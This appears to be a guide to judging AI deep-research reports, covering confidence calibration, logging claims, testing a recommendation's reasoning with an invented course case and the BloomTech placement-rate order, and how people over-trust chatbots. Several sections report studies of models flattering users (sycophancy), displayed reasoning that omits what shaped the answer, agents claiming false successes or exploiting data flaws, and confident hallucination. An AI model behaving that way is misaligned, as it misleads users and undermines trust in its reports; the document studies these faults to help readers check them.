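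A stated penalty may also change a model's behaviour only while the model can see it. *Do LLMs Know They Are Being Tested?* (2025) found that wording typical of an exam changed the output of an open model, GPT-OSS-20B. A model that sensibly declines to answer on a test with stated rules might go back to guessing for a user who gives none. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that people rarely mention a threshold. Their scheme also treats an answer as right, wrong or declined, but a research report can be partly right, for example about the gas price but not the radiators.

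Even clear instructions work only partly. *Efficiency Hallucination* (2026) asked models to speed up computer code, including some they could not improve. Without a stated penalty, they changed that code every time. When the instructions set a 90% threshold, they left it alone 44.4% of the time, and they never left code alone when an improvement was possible. Claude and GPT models left the code they could not improve alone 53% of the time, and Gemini models did so 27% of the time.

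Public tests have changed little. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) examined four benchmarks a year after the original paper, and none of them rewarded a model for declining to answer. But benchmark rules don't show how companies score answers in their own training. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* reports that GPT-5 hallucinates significantly less than earlier models, especially when it reasons, but still hallucinates.

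Training models to reason may make them worse at declining questions they can't answer. *Instrument Effects in Language-Model Honesty Evaluation* (2026) cites this finding from AbstentionBench, a test of that ability. The finding is compatible with reasoning models' good results on LifeEval, because a model can estimate odds well when a question asks for them and still fail to notice that another question has no answer.

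### How searching affects confidence

Unlike the models in most of these tests, a deep-research tool reads web pages before it answers. In *The Confidence Dichotomy*, Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) measured how this affects confidence. They compared three set-ups of one model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct: answering from memory, using a tool when instructed to, and using a tool after training with it. The tool was a search engine for factual questions and a program that ran the model's code for mathematics. They then averaged the stated confidence in answers to the questions that all three set-ups got wrong.

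| Questions | Tool | Confidence when wrong: memory | Instructed to use tool | Trained with tool | Accuracy: memory | Accuracy: trained with tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Search | 0.879 | 0.901 | 0.948 | 15.5% | 43.1% |
| HotpotQA | Search | 0.859 | 0.911 | 0.967 | 18.7% | 27.4% |
| AIME 2024 | Code | 0.968 | 0.915 | 0.868 | 12.2% | 18.2% |
| MATH-500 | Code | 0.971 | 0.913 | 0.890 | 63.4% | 77.0% |

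Learning to search made the model right almost three times as often on Natural Questions, but also more confident in its wrong answers. Learning to use code made it less confident in them. Xuan and colleagues suggest this is because a program gives clear feedback when a calculation fails, while a search nearly always returns something that looks relevant. For example, a search for heat-pump savings will find a percentage whether or not it applies to the owner's house.

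The model is very small, with about three billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), so these figures don't show how confident a commercial research tool is when it is wrong. Xuan and colleagues also tested search only on factual questions and code only on mathematics, so the subject may explain part of the difference between search and code. But they cite two earlier benchmarks of search agents in which models with tools had larger calibration errors than models without them.

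Training can narrow the gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy. When the team also rewarded the model for matching its confidence to its results, expected calibration error (ECE), a measure of that gap, fell by up to 68%. Accuracy remained competitive under the best version of the reward.

### Confidence before and after the answer

The timing of a model's confidence estimate also matters. In *DualStake*, Xu, Liang and colleagues (2026) asked small research agents for their confidence after the last search and again after they had written the answer, with no new pages read in between. In all four versions tested, the earlier estimate was better calibrated (lower ECE), although the later one was sometimes slightly better at ranking answers.

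To find out why, the team examined the internal state of one of the models. When stating its final confidence, the model chose the digit 9 with 57% probability whether its answer was right or wrong. Its internal state just after the last search better distinguished right answers from wrong ones. In runs with wrong answers, the researchers then replaced part of that state with the average from runs with right answers, which raised the final confidence by up to 0.36 of a digit. The same replacement at the end of the answer raised it by at most 0.07. The final confidence therefore depended more on the model's state after the last search than on the answer it had just written.

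These models had four to seven billion parameters. Users of commercial tools can't usually interrupt a run after its last search, but a reader can imitate the method in an ordinary chatbot by asking it to gather the evidence, then state how strongly that evidence points to one answer, and only then give the answer. This takes little effort to try, but Xu and colleagues did not test it with commercial models.

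### When confidence ranks claims but misstates the odds

A tool's confidence figures can put claims in the right order and still be wrong as probabilities. Xu and colleagues compared several ways of correcting overconfidence, and two of them had opposite faults on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions:

| Method | ECE | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling (a fixed correction after training) | 0.019 | 0.520 |
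| MSCR (Xuan and colleagues' training reward) | 0.424 | 0.787 |

The first method's figures were almost perfectly calibrated on average but were little help in telling right answers from wrong ones. The second method's figures were off by 42 points on average but ranked answers better than any other method's on that test.

This happens partly because a confidence figure may measure something related to truth but different from it. Yuan and colleagues say their agent's score measures how well the evidence it has gathered supports its current conclusion, not the probability that the final answer is correct. Such a score can rise and fall with the quality of the evidence and still be far too high when all the pages repeat one installer's claim.

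Even inaccurate percentages are useful if more reliable claims generally get higher ones, because the reader can then start by checking the decisive claims most likely to be wrong. But deciding whether a £300 survey is worth the money requires an accurate probability. If a tool gives every claim 90%, the reader can't even use the figures to choose which claim to check first.

### Confident and cautious wording

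Most reports express confidence in words, and readers respond to that wording. Steyvers and colleagues (2025) found that longer explanations made people trust a model's answers more, even though the answers were no more accurate. A deep-research report is a very long explanation, so its length can persuade a reader who hasn't checked any of it.

Models may also have learned to sound sure. *I-CALM* (2026) cites research showing that training on people's preferences can amplify overconfident language. Cautious wording isn't a reliable guide either, since many of the cautious reports in DeepTRACE gave only one side. Words such as "likely" are also vague, which makes them harder to compare with results than a number. If the report says that savings are "likely", the owner might take that to mean 60% and a neighbour 90%, and neither can later show that the tool was wrong.

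### Keeping a confidence log

The reader can find out what a tool's numbers mean by recording them and checking how the claims turn out:

1. Give the tool one decisive claim at a time, and ask for the probability that it is true and the grounds for that figure.
2. Ask what finding would change the figure most.
3. Write down the claim, the figure, the model and the date before checking anything.
4. Check the claim and record whether it held.

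The owner's log might begin like this:

| Claim | Stated | Grounds given | What would change it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| This house needs 12,000 kWh of heat a year | 90% | Average for houses of this age | A year of gas bills | Wrong: bills suggest 16,000 |
| The 2024 trial found a 20% saving with larger radiators | 95% | The trial's results table | A different figure in the table | Right |

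The grounds in the first row show that the tool never had a figure for this house. The fourth column lists what the owner should look up. If the tool answers with a long justification, the owner should search it for something to check and ignore how persuasive it sounds.

It also helps to ask separately whether the request left anything out. Matsnev had agents report uncertainty about the task separately from uncertainty about their next step. In tests where half the requests lacked important details, this made five models, including GPT-5.1, better at recognising when to ask for more information. In the heat-pump case, a tool might report high confidence in its sums even though the request didn't say whether the owner plans to keep the old radiators.

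Suppose that after some months the log contains 40 claims the tool stated with 90% confidence, and 28 of them (70%) held. Wilson's formula for proportions gives a 95% interval of 55% to 82%. If the tool were right 90% of the time, a result this poor would occur in about one in 2,600 such logs. The owner can conclude that claims this tool states with 90% confidence are right closer to 70% of the time.

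That changes which checks are worth paying for. If an error costs £5,000 and a check catches 80% of errors, the check is worth up to 0.1 × 0.8 × £5,000 = £400 at the stated 90%. At 70%, it is worth up to £1,200, and even at 82%, the top of the interval, it is worth up to £720. A £600 check that looked too expensive at 90% is therefore justified.

A short log is much weaker evidence. If seven of the first ten claims held up, the share would again be 70%, but the interval would run from 40% to 89%, so the tool might be only slightly overconfident.

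The same log can show whether the tool gives higher confidence to claims that are more likely to hold. Suppose it also contains 20 claims stated at 60% confidence, of which eight (40%) held. Both groups fell 20 points short of their stated confidence, but the claims with higher confidence still held more often. The owner could then check the 60% claims first and subtract about 20 points from either figure. This correction is rough because, with only 20 claims, the interval for the second group runs from 22% to 61%.

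The log should include some claims chosen at random, because recording only those that already look doubtful would make the tool seem worse than it is. Claims that the owner couldn't settle need their own column, because counting them as right would hide errors. When claims share a source, the true uncertainty is wider than the interval suggests. The owner should also record easy and hard questions separately, since models tend to be most overconfident on the hard ones.

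A log applies to one model on one kind of question. When the company replaces the model, the old results are only a starting guess. The change from Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 shows how quickly calibration can shift. A reader without a log can use the tool's figures to decide which claims to check first, and estimate the chance of error by checking a random sample of the report's claims.

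## Testing the reasoning behind a recommendation

A report can give bad advice even when every claim in it is true, because a recommendation also depends on the reasoning that links the claims to the choice. The report may leave out the best option, apply an average to an unusual person or treat a correlation as a cause. It may also contain a slip in a sum, or rank the options by values the reader never stated. Five tests help to find these faults:

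| Test | What it helps to find |
|---|---|
| List the premises | Missing options and unstated values |
| Redo the sums | Arithmetic slips and omitted costs |
| Ask for the best case against | Correlation read as cause |
| Find the base rate | Averages applied to an unusual person |
| Compute the break-even value | The uncertain figure that decides the choice |

A break-even value is the value of an uncertain quantity at which the better choice changes.

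### An invented case: the one-year course

In this invented case, an office worker who earns $42,000 a year asks a deep-research tool whether to take a one-year course in data analysis that costs $15,000. The report recommends the course, stating that 91% of graduates find work at $58,000, so the worker would recover the full cost of $57,000 in 3.9 years. The worker has already decided that the course is worth taking only if it pays for itself within five years.

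Listing the premises means writing down everything that has to be true for the recommendation to follow:

1. The course costs $57,000, made up of $15,000 in fees and $42,000 in lost pay.
2. 91% of graduates find work.
3. Those who find work start at $58,000.
4. The worker would finish the course and do as well as the average graduate.
5. Without the course, the worker would go on earning $42,000.
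6. The only alternative is to stay in the present job.
7. The worker cares mainly about how soon the money comes back.

Only the first three appear in the report. Checking its citations would never test the other four, because the report doesn't state them.

The next test is to redo the sum:

years to recover the cost = total cost / (share who find work × rise in pay)

The report's figures give 57,000 / (0.91 × 16,000) = 3.9 years, so the arithmetic is right. If the tool had counted only the fees and left out the lost pay, it would have estimated repayment in about one year.

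The worker then opens the school's page on graduate outcomes. Only 54% of graduates answered the survey, and the 91% is a share of those who answered. The $58,000 is the average for everyone in the occupation, including people with long experience, while the school's graduates start at $47,000.

Nobody knows how many of the other 46% found work. If half did, the placement rate is 0.54 × 91% + 0.46 × 50% = 72%. Pay rises by only $5,000 a year, so recovering the $57,000 cost takes 57,000 / (0.72 × 5,000) = 15.8 years.

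The worker can see which correction matters more by trying each one separately:

| Share who find work | Years at $58,000 | Years at $47,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 95% (every non-respondent found work) | 3.7 | 12.0 |
| 91% (the report's figure) | 3.9 | 12.5 |
| 72% (half of non-respondents found work) | 4.9 | 15.8 |
| 49% (no non-respondent found work) | 7.2 | 23.2 |

Correcting the placement rate to 72% leaves the course just inside the five-year limit, but correcting the pay puts it far outside. To find the break-even pay, the worker sets the number of years to five and solves for the starting salary:

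42,000 + 57,000 / (5 × 0.72) = about $57,800.

The report's $58,000 is just above that figure, and the school's $47,000 is well below it. Even if every graduate found work, starting pay would have to be $53,400 to break even. The claim about starting pay therefore decides the choice, and the worker doesn't need to resolve the question of the missing survey answers. If the $58,000 had been right, the placement rate would have mattered a great deal, because the break-even rate at that salary is 71%.

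These sums ignore tax, treat a dollar earned in ten years as equal to a dollar today, and assume that graduates who don't find work go back to their old pay. A flat 20% tax on pay would lengthen the payback period from 15.8 years to 16.8, and discounting future earnings at 3% a year would lengthen it to about 22. Faster pay growth in the new career would shorten it. If the $5,000 gap widened by $1,000 every year, the worker would recover the cost in the ninth year, which is much sooner but still too late.

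### BloomTech's placement rates

A school can advertise a much higher job placement rate than it reports privately. In April 2024 the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) issued an order against BloomTech, a coding school formerly known as Lambda School, and its chief executive, Austen Allred. From 2017 to 2019 they claimed that employers hired 86% of the school's students within six months, according to the CFPB's *Consent Order* (2024). From 2019 the school advertised rates of at least 71% but privately reported rates closer to 50% to investors. For 2020 graduates, the rate in the first half of 2021 was about 30%. Allred also tweeted that one cohort had a 100% placement rate, then admitted in a private message that the sample was one student.

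BloomTech and Allred accepted the order without admitting or denying these findings. They agreed to pay over $164,000, and the order permanently bans the school from consumer lending (Arrojas, 2024, *Coding Bootcamp Disciplined for Deceiving Students, Lending Practices*).

An AI report that took the 86% placement rate from BloomTech's website would have had a real source that supported its claim exactly. If the invented course led to jobs paying $58,000, students would recover its cost in 4.1 years at a placement rate of 86%, 7.1 years at 50% and 11.9 years at 30%. Anyone relying on a school's figure should ask how many students enrolled, finished and answered the survey, and which jobs count.

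BloomTech also gave students a reason to trust its figures. Most of them paid through agreements under which they owed the school 17% of their income once they earned more than $50,000 a year in a related job, up to a total of $30,000. The school advertised that it made money only when its students did. But the CFPB found that it often sold these agreements to investors soon after students signed them, and so got paid whether or not the students found work. The advertised claim would have been a reasonable basis for trusting the school if it had been true.

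### What correct sums leave out

Lost pay makes up almost three-quarters of the cost of the invented course, but the report doesn't consider part-time study. If a part-time version had the same fees and results, the worker could keep the present salary and recover the $15,000 in 4.2 years, which would meet the five-year limit even with the corrected figures. The worker could also apply for junior posts now, or ask the employer to pay for training.

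No graduate takes the average of 15.8 years to recover the cost. The 72% who find work recover it in 11.4 years, and the other 28% never do. To judge which group they are more likely to join, the worker needs a base rate, which is how often people in a similar position succeed. The industry average may be the wrong base rate. In 2020, nearly half of BloomTech's students had no degree or professional qualification when they enrolled, while the average student on a coding course has at least a bachelor's degree. A worker without a degree should look for the results of graduates without degrees, and treat the overall rate as optimistic if the school can't supply them.

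Graduates may also earn more for reasons unrelated to the course. People who give up a year's pay to retrain may be ambitious enough to have found better jobs anyway. If similar people who skip the course reach $45,000 over the same period, the course adds only $2,000 a year for those who find work. The best evidence would compare students with applicants who qualified for a place but didn't take it.

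Asking a model for the best case against the course can bring up this objection and the missing options. But the model will argue against almost anything if asked. *Confirming Our Biases?* (2026) tested prompts that asked models to support or challenge a view, and reports that the models consistently argued in the requested direction. The worker should therefore ignore how forceful the case sounds and check its premises, such as any claim about what people earn without the course.

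Break-even values can also help people weigh personal preferences. After five years, the course would have returned about $18,000 of its $57,000 cost on average. A worker who dislikes the present job can then decide whether changing career is worth the remaining $39,000. Someone else might be unable to live for a year without pay, however good the eventual return. The tool can't account for either fact unless the user mentions it, but mentioning a preference can bias the answer.

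### How the question shapes the answer

Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, measured what happens when a user includes a wrong guess in a question. They invented people and events so that models couldn't answer from memory, and wrote short documents that supported either the right answer or a wrong one. Each model searched these documents and chose which to open. In one condition, the user only asked the question. In another, the user also suggested the wrong answer, admitted to being unsure and asked the model to check.

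| Model | Accuracy lost because of the wrong guess | Main change in the search |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.5 points | Found less contrary evidence |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 42.0 points | Found less contrary evidence |
| Qwen3-Next | 34.0 points | Opened less contrary evidence |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 21.5 points | Often erred after opening it |
| GLM-5 | 21.2 points | Often erred after opening it |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15.2 points | Often erred after opening it |
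| Claude Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 | None detected | None detected |

Asking a model to check a guess is therefore safe with some models and risky with others. The search tool matched keywords, so a query that repeated the guess tended to return pages about the wrong person. A better search engine might reduce the damage to the two GPT models, but it would help less with the models that opened the contrary evidence and still got the answer wrong.

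Telling the models to search for evidence against their leading answer raised GLM-5's accuracy by 30 points and Qwen3-Next's by 23. But it lowered MiniMax's by 10.5, even though MiniMax opened more of the contrary evidence.

The order of the search results mattered too. Putting the document for the wrong answer first made nine of the ten models Xiao and Yu tested more likely to adopt that answer, by 8 to 66 points. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) found a similar effect in *Search Shapes Conclusions*, using studies from real medical reviews. They scored each study from −1 (against a claim) to 1 (for it) and gave two open models the same studies in opposite orders. Reversing the order changed the average score of the studies the models read by 0.24. An early page can lead a tool to search for similar evidence and stop before it finds opposing evidence.

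The user's description of earlier evidence can also change how readily a model reaches a positive conclusion. In a study from November 2026, Liu (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Model Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability*, gave AI agents 700 months of simulated investment returns and eight series that might predict them. Each agent built a forecasting model and decided whether it would beat a forecast based on the historical average. The agents analysed the same 160 data sets under three sets of instructions. One added a sentence saying that timing the market was very unlikely to work, one added nothing, and one added that earlier research pointed to a genuine signal. The table shows how often each agent concluded that its model would win:

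| Agent | Sceptical sentence | Neutral | Optimistic sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 32% | 46% | 61% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 19% | 38% | 59% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 34% | 68% | 87% |

Some sequences of returns in the data repeated, and some of Terra's models exploited this flaw. When Liu counted those runs again in the way least favourable to the finding, the gap between Terra's optimistic and sceptical results fell from 53 points to 42, so the wording still made a large difference.

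Some change is reasonable, because good earlier research reduces the need for new evidence. But if the worker writes that courses like this are usually worthwhile and the tool then gives the same answer, the worker may count the same belief twice, by taking the answer as independent confirmation when the belief helped to produce it.

Neutral instructions didn't make the agents reliable either. On 110 other data sets that contained no signal, four agents still claimed success in 16% to 44% of cases, compared with 8% for a conventional statistical test. Liu then told the three commercial agents to claim success only if the result would pass a test at the 5% significance level, allowing for every model they had tried:

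| Agent | False alarms: no rule | With rule | Real signals detected: no rule | With rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 34% | 3% | 74% | 45% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 20% | 0% | 59% | 6% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 41% | 1% | 71% | 15% |

The rule nearly eliminated false alarms, but the two GPT agents also missed most of the real signals. If half of all data sets contained a signal this strong, a positive conclusion from Opus would be right 69% of the time without the rule and 94% with it.

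The worker can set a similar standard by asking the tool to recommend the course only if recent graduates' actual starting pay would repay the cost within five years. A strict rule makes sense when mistakenly taking the course costs $57,000 and mistakenly turning it down means waiting a year for the next intake. The same strictness would rule out too many good options if the worker were choosing a free trial lesson.

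These experiments used fictional facts and simulated markets, but wording also affects models' answers to more familiar questions. *FramingQA* (2026) tested nine open models on questions in fields including law, medicine and finance, changing the wording but not the facts. Models that were accurate on each wording separately could still answer the same question differently when its wording changed.

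### Sycophancy in advice

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or reassure the user at the expense of sound advice. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 models with people who had responded to the same kinds of personal question. The models endorsed what the user had done or planned to do 49% more often than people did. That figure appears to be in percentage points, since it matches the average of the study's three results (48, 51 and 47). For the second result, the models sided with the writer in 51% of 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong.

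In three experiments with 2,405 people, those who received agreeable replies from an AI model became more convinced that they were right in a personal conflict and less willing to apologise or make amends. They also trusted the agreeable model more and were more inclined to use it again. A user's satisfaction with advice is therefore a poor sign of its quality.

Anthropic reported a much lower rate for its own model, but it measured something different. In a passage that Willison quotes, the company found sycophancy in 9% of conversations in which people asked Claude for personal guidance, with rates of 25% for relationships and 38% for spirituality. It used an automatic classifier to check for signs such as Claude's willingness to push back. Cheng and colleagues counted endorsements of the user's actions, many of them in cases chosen because the user was in the wrong.

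Small changes in a question's wording can affect whether a model agrees with the user. In *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, Parikh (2026) asked 106 models about 20 personal choices, each between two defensible options. Half were matters of taste, such as a cat's name, and half were more serious, such as job offers or whether to rent or buy. Parikh asked about each option in turn, so a model's own preference cancelled out. When the user claimed to have settled on an option before asking whether it was better, agreement rose by 24 points on average, and it rose in 105 of the 106 models.

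Sounding unsure didn't remove the bias. In the main version of the test, models said yes to 48% of plain questions ("Is Luna the better choice?"), 41% of statements ending in "right?" and 68% of those ending in "maybe?". The "maybe?" figure may be higher partly because a model can accept that either option might be better. Parikh allowed only yes-or-no answers, so the results don't show how much a longer answer would change.

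*Ask don't tell* (Dubois, Ududec and colleagues, 2026) found more sycophancy in response to statements than to questions, and it increased with the certainty the user expressed. That seems to conflict with Parikh's result for "right?", but newer models may have learned to resist that phrase, since they were still sycophantic when users stated the same preference without it. In both studies, asking a plain question was safer than stating a preference. Turning statements into questions also reduced sycophancy more reliably than telling the model not to be sycophantic.

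Sycophantic advice can still improve decisions. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave 1,510 Americans ten tasks each from a set of 30, such as dividing savings between a safe account and a stock fund or estimating a tax bill. Participants first said which way they were leaning, then decided either alone or after a short chat with GPT-4o or GPT-5.2.

The models in Conlon and Schwardmann's study were sycophantic, as 62% of the considerations they raised favoured the user's leaning. Yet the chats brought the choices of people with opposite leanings closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations, and improved accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations on tasks with a correct answer. Of 249 researchers who predicted the results, 82% had expected the chats to push people further apart. Making the models more sycophantic weakened the moderating effect, so sycophancy did some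 harm. Even then, the chats didn't leave people detectably further apart than deciding alone did.

The two sets of experiments are compatible because Cheng and colleagues compared an agreeable AI with a critical one, while Conlon and Schwardmann compared AI advice with no advice. A one-sided answer can still tell people something they had overlooked. But the tasks were short, most had small stakes, and participants saw the relevant facts on the screen. Someone choosing a course has to find the facts first, and a search that favours the user's leaning may miss them.

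### Asking from both sides

The remedy is to ask neutrally, then from the opposite side, in separate sessions:

1. Open a new session, describe the situation and ask an open question that reveals no preference.
2. Open another session and ask as someone who leans the other way.
3. Compare the premises and figures in the two answers.
4. Check any premise that appears in only one answer and would change the choice.

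The worker, who hopes to take the course, might first ask, "I earn $42,000. What are the main ways to move into data analysis, and what would each cost and return?" This question doesn't mention the course, so the answer can include alternatives. The worker might then ask, "I'm inclined to turn down this one-year course and keep my job. Is that sensible?"

If the model recommends the course again in the second session, that is stronger support than a recommendation to someone who wanted to take it, because the model had to contradict the user. If it advises against the course, the two answers probably rest on different premises, such as $58,000 in one and $47,000 in the other, which the worker can then check. The decisive figures need checking even if the answers match, because both may rely on the same false source.

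A reader who doesn't want to feign doubt can mention it without claiming to share it. For example, *SyPS* (2026), a test of how prompts affect sycophancy, includes the wording "Some people think my view on this may actually be wrong."

Separate sessions matter because earlier work can influence later work. Xiao and Yu gave nine models a record of ten search steps that had led nowhere. Eight of them were then less likely to change direction than after an equally long record of neutral searches. For seven the drop was between 4 and 17 percentage points, while Qwen3-Next went from changing direction in 87% of runs to 23.5%. Some products also remember earlier conversations, so a new session is separate only if that feature is turned off first.

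Challenging a model's first answer in the same session is a poor way to test its reasoning. *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) cites research showing that the question "Are you sure?" can make a model abandon a correct answer. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes another study, in which models switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 14.7% of cases after the user disagreed. A changed answer therefore doesn't show that the first one was wrong.

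The evidence for the full routine is indirect because these studies tested its parts, not whether people who follow it make better decisions. The routine takes only one or two extra requests, which is little effort compared with $57,000.

### What displayed reasoning shows

Many tools display some of their reasoning, but it may leave out something that influenced the answer. Researchers test for this by adding a hint to a question, seeing whether the hint changes the answer, and checking whether the reasoning mentions it. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes an earlier evaluation in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only 25% of the cases where it had influenced the answer, and DeepSeek-R1 in only 39%. The reasoning that left out the hint was longer than the reasoning that mentioned it, so length is not evidence that the reasoning is complete.

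Those models date from early 2025, but newer research describes related problems. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) examined models' reasoning when they had to faithfully represent a source whose claims they might reject. In 65% of cases, Claude Sonnet argued in its reasoning that the source was misinformation, then departed from it in its answer. GPT-4o's most common failure was to depart from the source without mentioning it. DeepSeek-V3 did best, staying faithful in 81% of cases.

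*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reviews research suggesting that displayed reasoning tends to be more reliable when the model needs it to reach the answer. Models can also keep writing long after they have settled on an answer. The steps of a long calculation therefore probably reveal more about how the model reached its answer than a page of reasons for a recommendation it could have made immediately.

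Either kind can help a reader find premises and calculations to check. The displayed reasoning might show that the tool took the $58,000 from a page about the whole occupation. The worker can open that page and confirm the mistake, even if the text is a poor record of how the model reached its answer. But the reasoning can't establish that the worker's enthusiasm didn't influence the recommendation. The worker can test that by removing the enthusiasm from the request and running it several times, because identical requests can produce different recommendations.

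## Why people skip checks, and which skills help

Many researchers admit that they don't check references, although they have more training and more reason to do so than most people. Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) surveyed researchers for *GHOSTCITE* and received 94 usable replies. Of those who replied, 39 (41.5%) said they paste reference entries into their papers without checking them. Among the 75 who use AI tools for research, 13 said they cite papers that the AI suggested without reading them. Only 30 people answered as reviewers, who assess other researchers' papers before publication, and 23 of them (76.7%) said they do not check references thoroughly.

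The samples are small, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 32% to 52% for authors and from 59% to 88% for reviewers. People also tend to overstate their diligence in surveys. Xu and colleagues suspect this happened here, because 86.7% reported verifying but 41.5% admitted to pasting entries unchecked.

Most respondents were aware of the danger, so ignorance doesn't explain why people skip checks. Of the 94 respondents, 72 called invented citations a major problem or a critical crisis, and 31 of the 75 AI users said they came across them often or very often.

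A better explanation is that skipping a check usually has no bad consequences. Xu and colleagues also examined 56,381 papers from eight computing conferences and found an invalid reference in 604 of them, or 1.07%. The share was 1.61% in 2025, up from an average of 0.89% over the previous five years. Their program compared only titles, so it missed some errors, but a reviewer who looked up every reference would still find no errors in most papers. Errors that get through can spread. One wrong title, for a paper on a method called AugMix, appeared in 16 papers, possibly because a website's "cite" button supplied it.

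### What people open

People can overstate how carefully they check, and recording what they do avoids this problem. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, gave 199 people six factual questions, such as which South American country has the most plant species after Brazil. A chatbot running on GPT-4.1 showed an answer with working links beside each question, and the researchers deliberately made three of the six answers wrong. Participants could use any other source, and a browser extension logged the pages they opened.

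Of the 199 people, 82 opened at least one page that was not an AI tool for every one of the six questions, 54 did so for some questions, and 63 never did. Whether the chatbot was right or wrong had no detectable effect on whether people looked elsewhere, so their checks followed personal habit and were not concentrated on the answers that needed them.

Only 1% of the non-AI pages that people opened were ones the chatbot had linked to. Most of those who checked ran a new web search instead, perhaps because the researchers had put a search button next to the chatbot. A new search can turn up contrary evidence, but it won't show whether a cited page supports the claim.

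These participants knew the extension was recording them, and many other people abandoned the survey when they learned they had to install it. Those who stayed may have checked more than they would at home.

Visani Scozzi, Makri and Madhyastha (2026), in *Although Powerful, it's not Infallible*, watched 16 academic researchers use AI tools for half an hour on tasks the participants had already planned. The team did not tell them beforehand that it was interested in verification. None of the participants who used Gemini tried its built-in double-check feature. The group is too small to estimate how often researchers in general use such features, but the result suggests that people won't necessarily use a checking feature just because a product has one.

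People also question AI less when it produces something that looks finished. Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026) analysed 9,830 conversations with its model Claude from one week in January 2026. In about 12% of them, Claude produced a finished output, such as a document or program. People in these conversations were more likely than those in other conversations to clarify their goal (by 14.7 percentage points) and specify a format (14.5 points), but less likely to point out missing context (5.2 points), check facts (3.7 points) or question Claude's reasoning (3.1 points).

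A deep-research report is also a finished document, so the pattern may well apply to it. But the comparison doesn't show that polish caused the difference. Some artifacts, such as page layouts, contain few facts to check, and people may have tested a program or shown a draft to a colleague without mentioning it in the chat.

### Why people accept wrong answers

Checking takes effort that is hard to justify when most answers seem fine. Xu and colleagues needed 16 people and about a month to check 2,530 suspicious references by hand. Yazan and colleagues cite experiments in which people who searched with a chatbot made fewer queries, felt more satisfied, and tended to accept the first answer even on hard tasks.

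People can sensibly save effort by handing a well-defined task to a tool, such as a sum to a calculator, while keeping control of the problem. Psychologists call this cognitive offloading. By contrast, Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, use "cognitive surrender" to mean adopting an AI's answer as one's own with little scrutiny. The idea extends older research on automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's suggestion even when other evidence contradicts it.

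In three experiments, Shaw and Nave gave 1,372 people puzzles adapted from a test that tempts people into quick wrong answers. Some participants could consult a chatbot that had been secretly instructed to give right or wrong answers, and they did so on more than half of the puzzles. In the first experiment, accuracy was 25 percentage points higher when the chatbot was right than among people without a chatbot, and 15 points lower when it was wrong. Using the chatbot also made people more confident, even after it had misled them.

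The pattern persisted under time pressure. It also persisted when people were paid for right answers and given immediate feedback, though payment and feedback may have weakened it. People surrendered more often if they trusted AI more, scored lower on reasoning ability, or enjoyed effortful thinking less.

The Next Web's *Wharton researchers coined ‘cognitive surrender’* reports that participants accepted wrong answers 80% of the time. Accuracy fell by only 15 points because many people get such puzzles wrong without help, so accepting a wrong answer often made no difference to their score. By the same figures, a chatbot that was right more than 37.5% of the time would have raised average accuracy (15 / (25 + 15) = 0.375). Following a fairly reliable tool is therefore a reasonable habit for small questions, but it becomes dangerous when one wrong answer can cost a year's pay.

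To find out what people do when following the AI is never sensible, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, used questions that the AI nearly always got wrong. In five experiments, 3,132 people answered questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and could always say that they didn't know. In some versions they earned 10 cents for a right answer and lost 10 cents for a wrong one. The table shows how often they declined to answer:

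| Experiment | No AI | AI available | No AI, paid for accuracy | AI available, paid for accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a: live chatbot | 36% | 6% | n/a | n/a |
| 1b: wrong answers prepared in advance | 44% | 3% | n/a | n/a |
| 2: one explanation of the payment | 17% | 1% | 21% | 2% |
| 3: reminder before every question | 32% | 2% | 41% | 8% |
| 4: AI's answer shown automatically | 35% | 1% | 39% | 7% |

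In the second experiment, without payment, access to the AI cut correct answers from 28% to 10% while average confidence rose from 30 to 76. The results show how easily people stop thinking "I don't know" once they have an answer. A homeowner who had no idea how much heat the house needs may stop noticing that once a report gives a figure of 12,000 kilowatt-hours. But the questions were trivial, the stakes were tiny, and newer models, including GPT-5.5, got most of the film questions right when the team tried them, so the results don't show how often AI advice is wrong.

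The way an answer reads also affects how much people trust it. Yazan and colleagues cite research in which a conversational format made information seem more credible than static text and made inaccuracies harder to spot. In another study they cite, people called a chatbot more reliable than web search because its answers "sounded reasonable".

In one experiment, half the participants saw a neutral chatbot and half saw a friendly one that opened with "Amazing question!" and used emojis. The friendly version roughly doubled the odds that people would choose its wrong answer, though the data are compatible with anything from a slight increase to a fourfold one. Only seven of the 199 participants mentioned the tone when they explained how they decided what to trust.

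Warmth may make people agree more with a chatbot whether its answers are right or wrong. Yazan and colleagues emphasise that the effect was statistically significant only for wrong answers, but the estimate for right answers was almost as large and narrowly missed significance. Warmth had no detectable effect on overall accuracy or on whether people checked.

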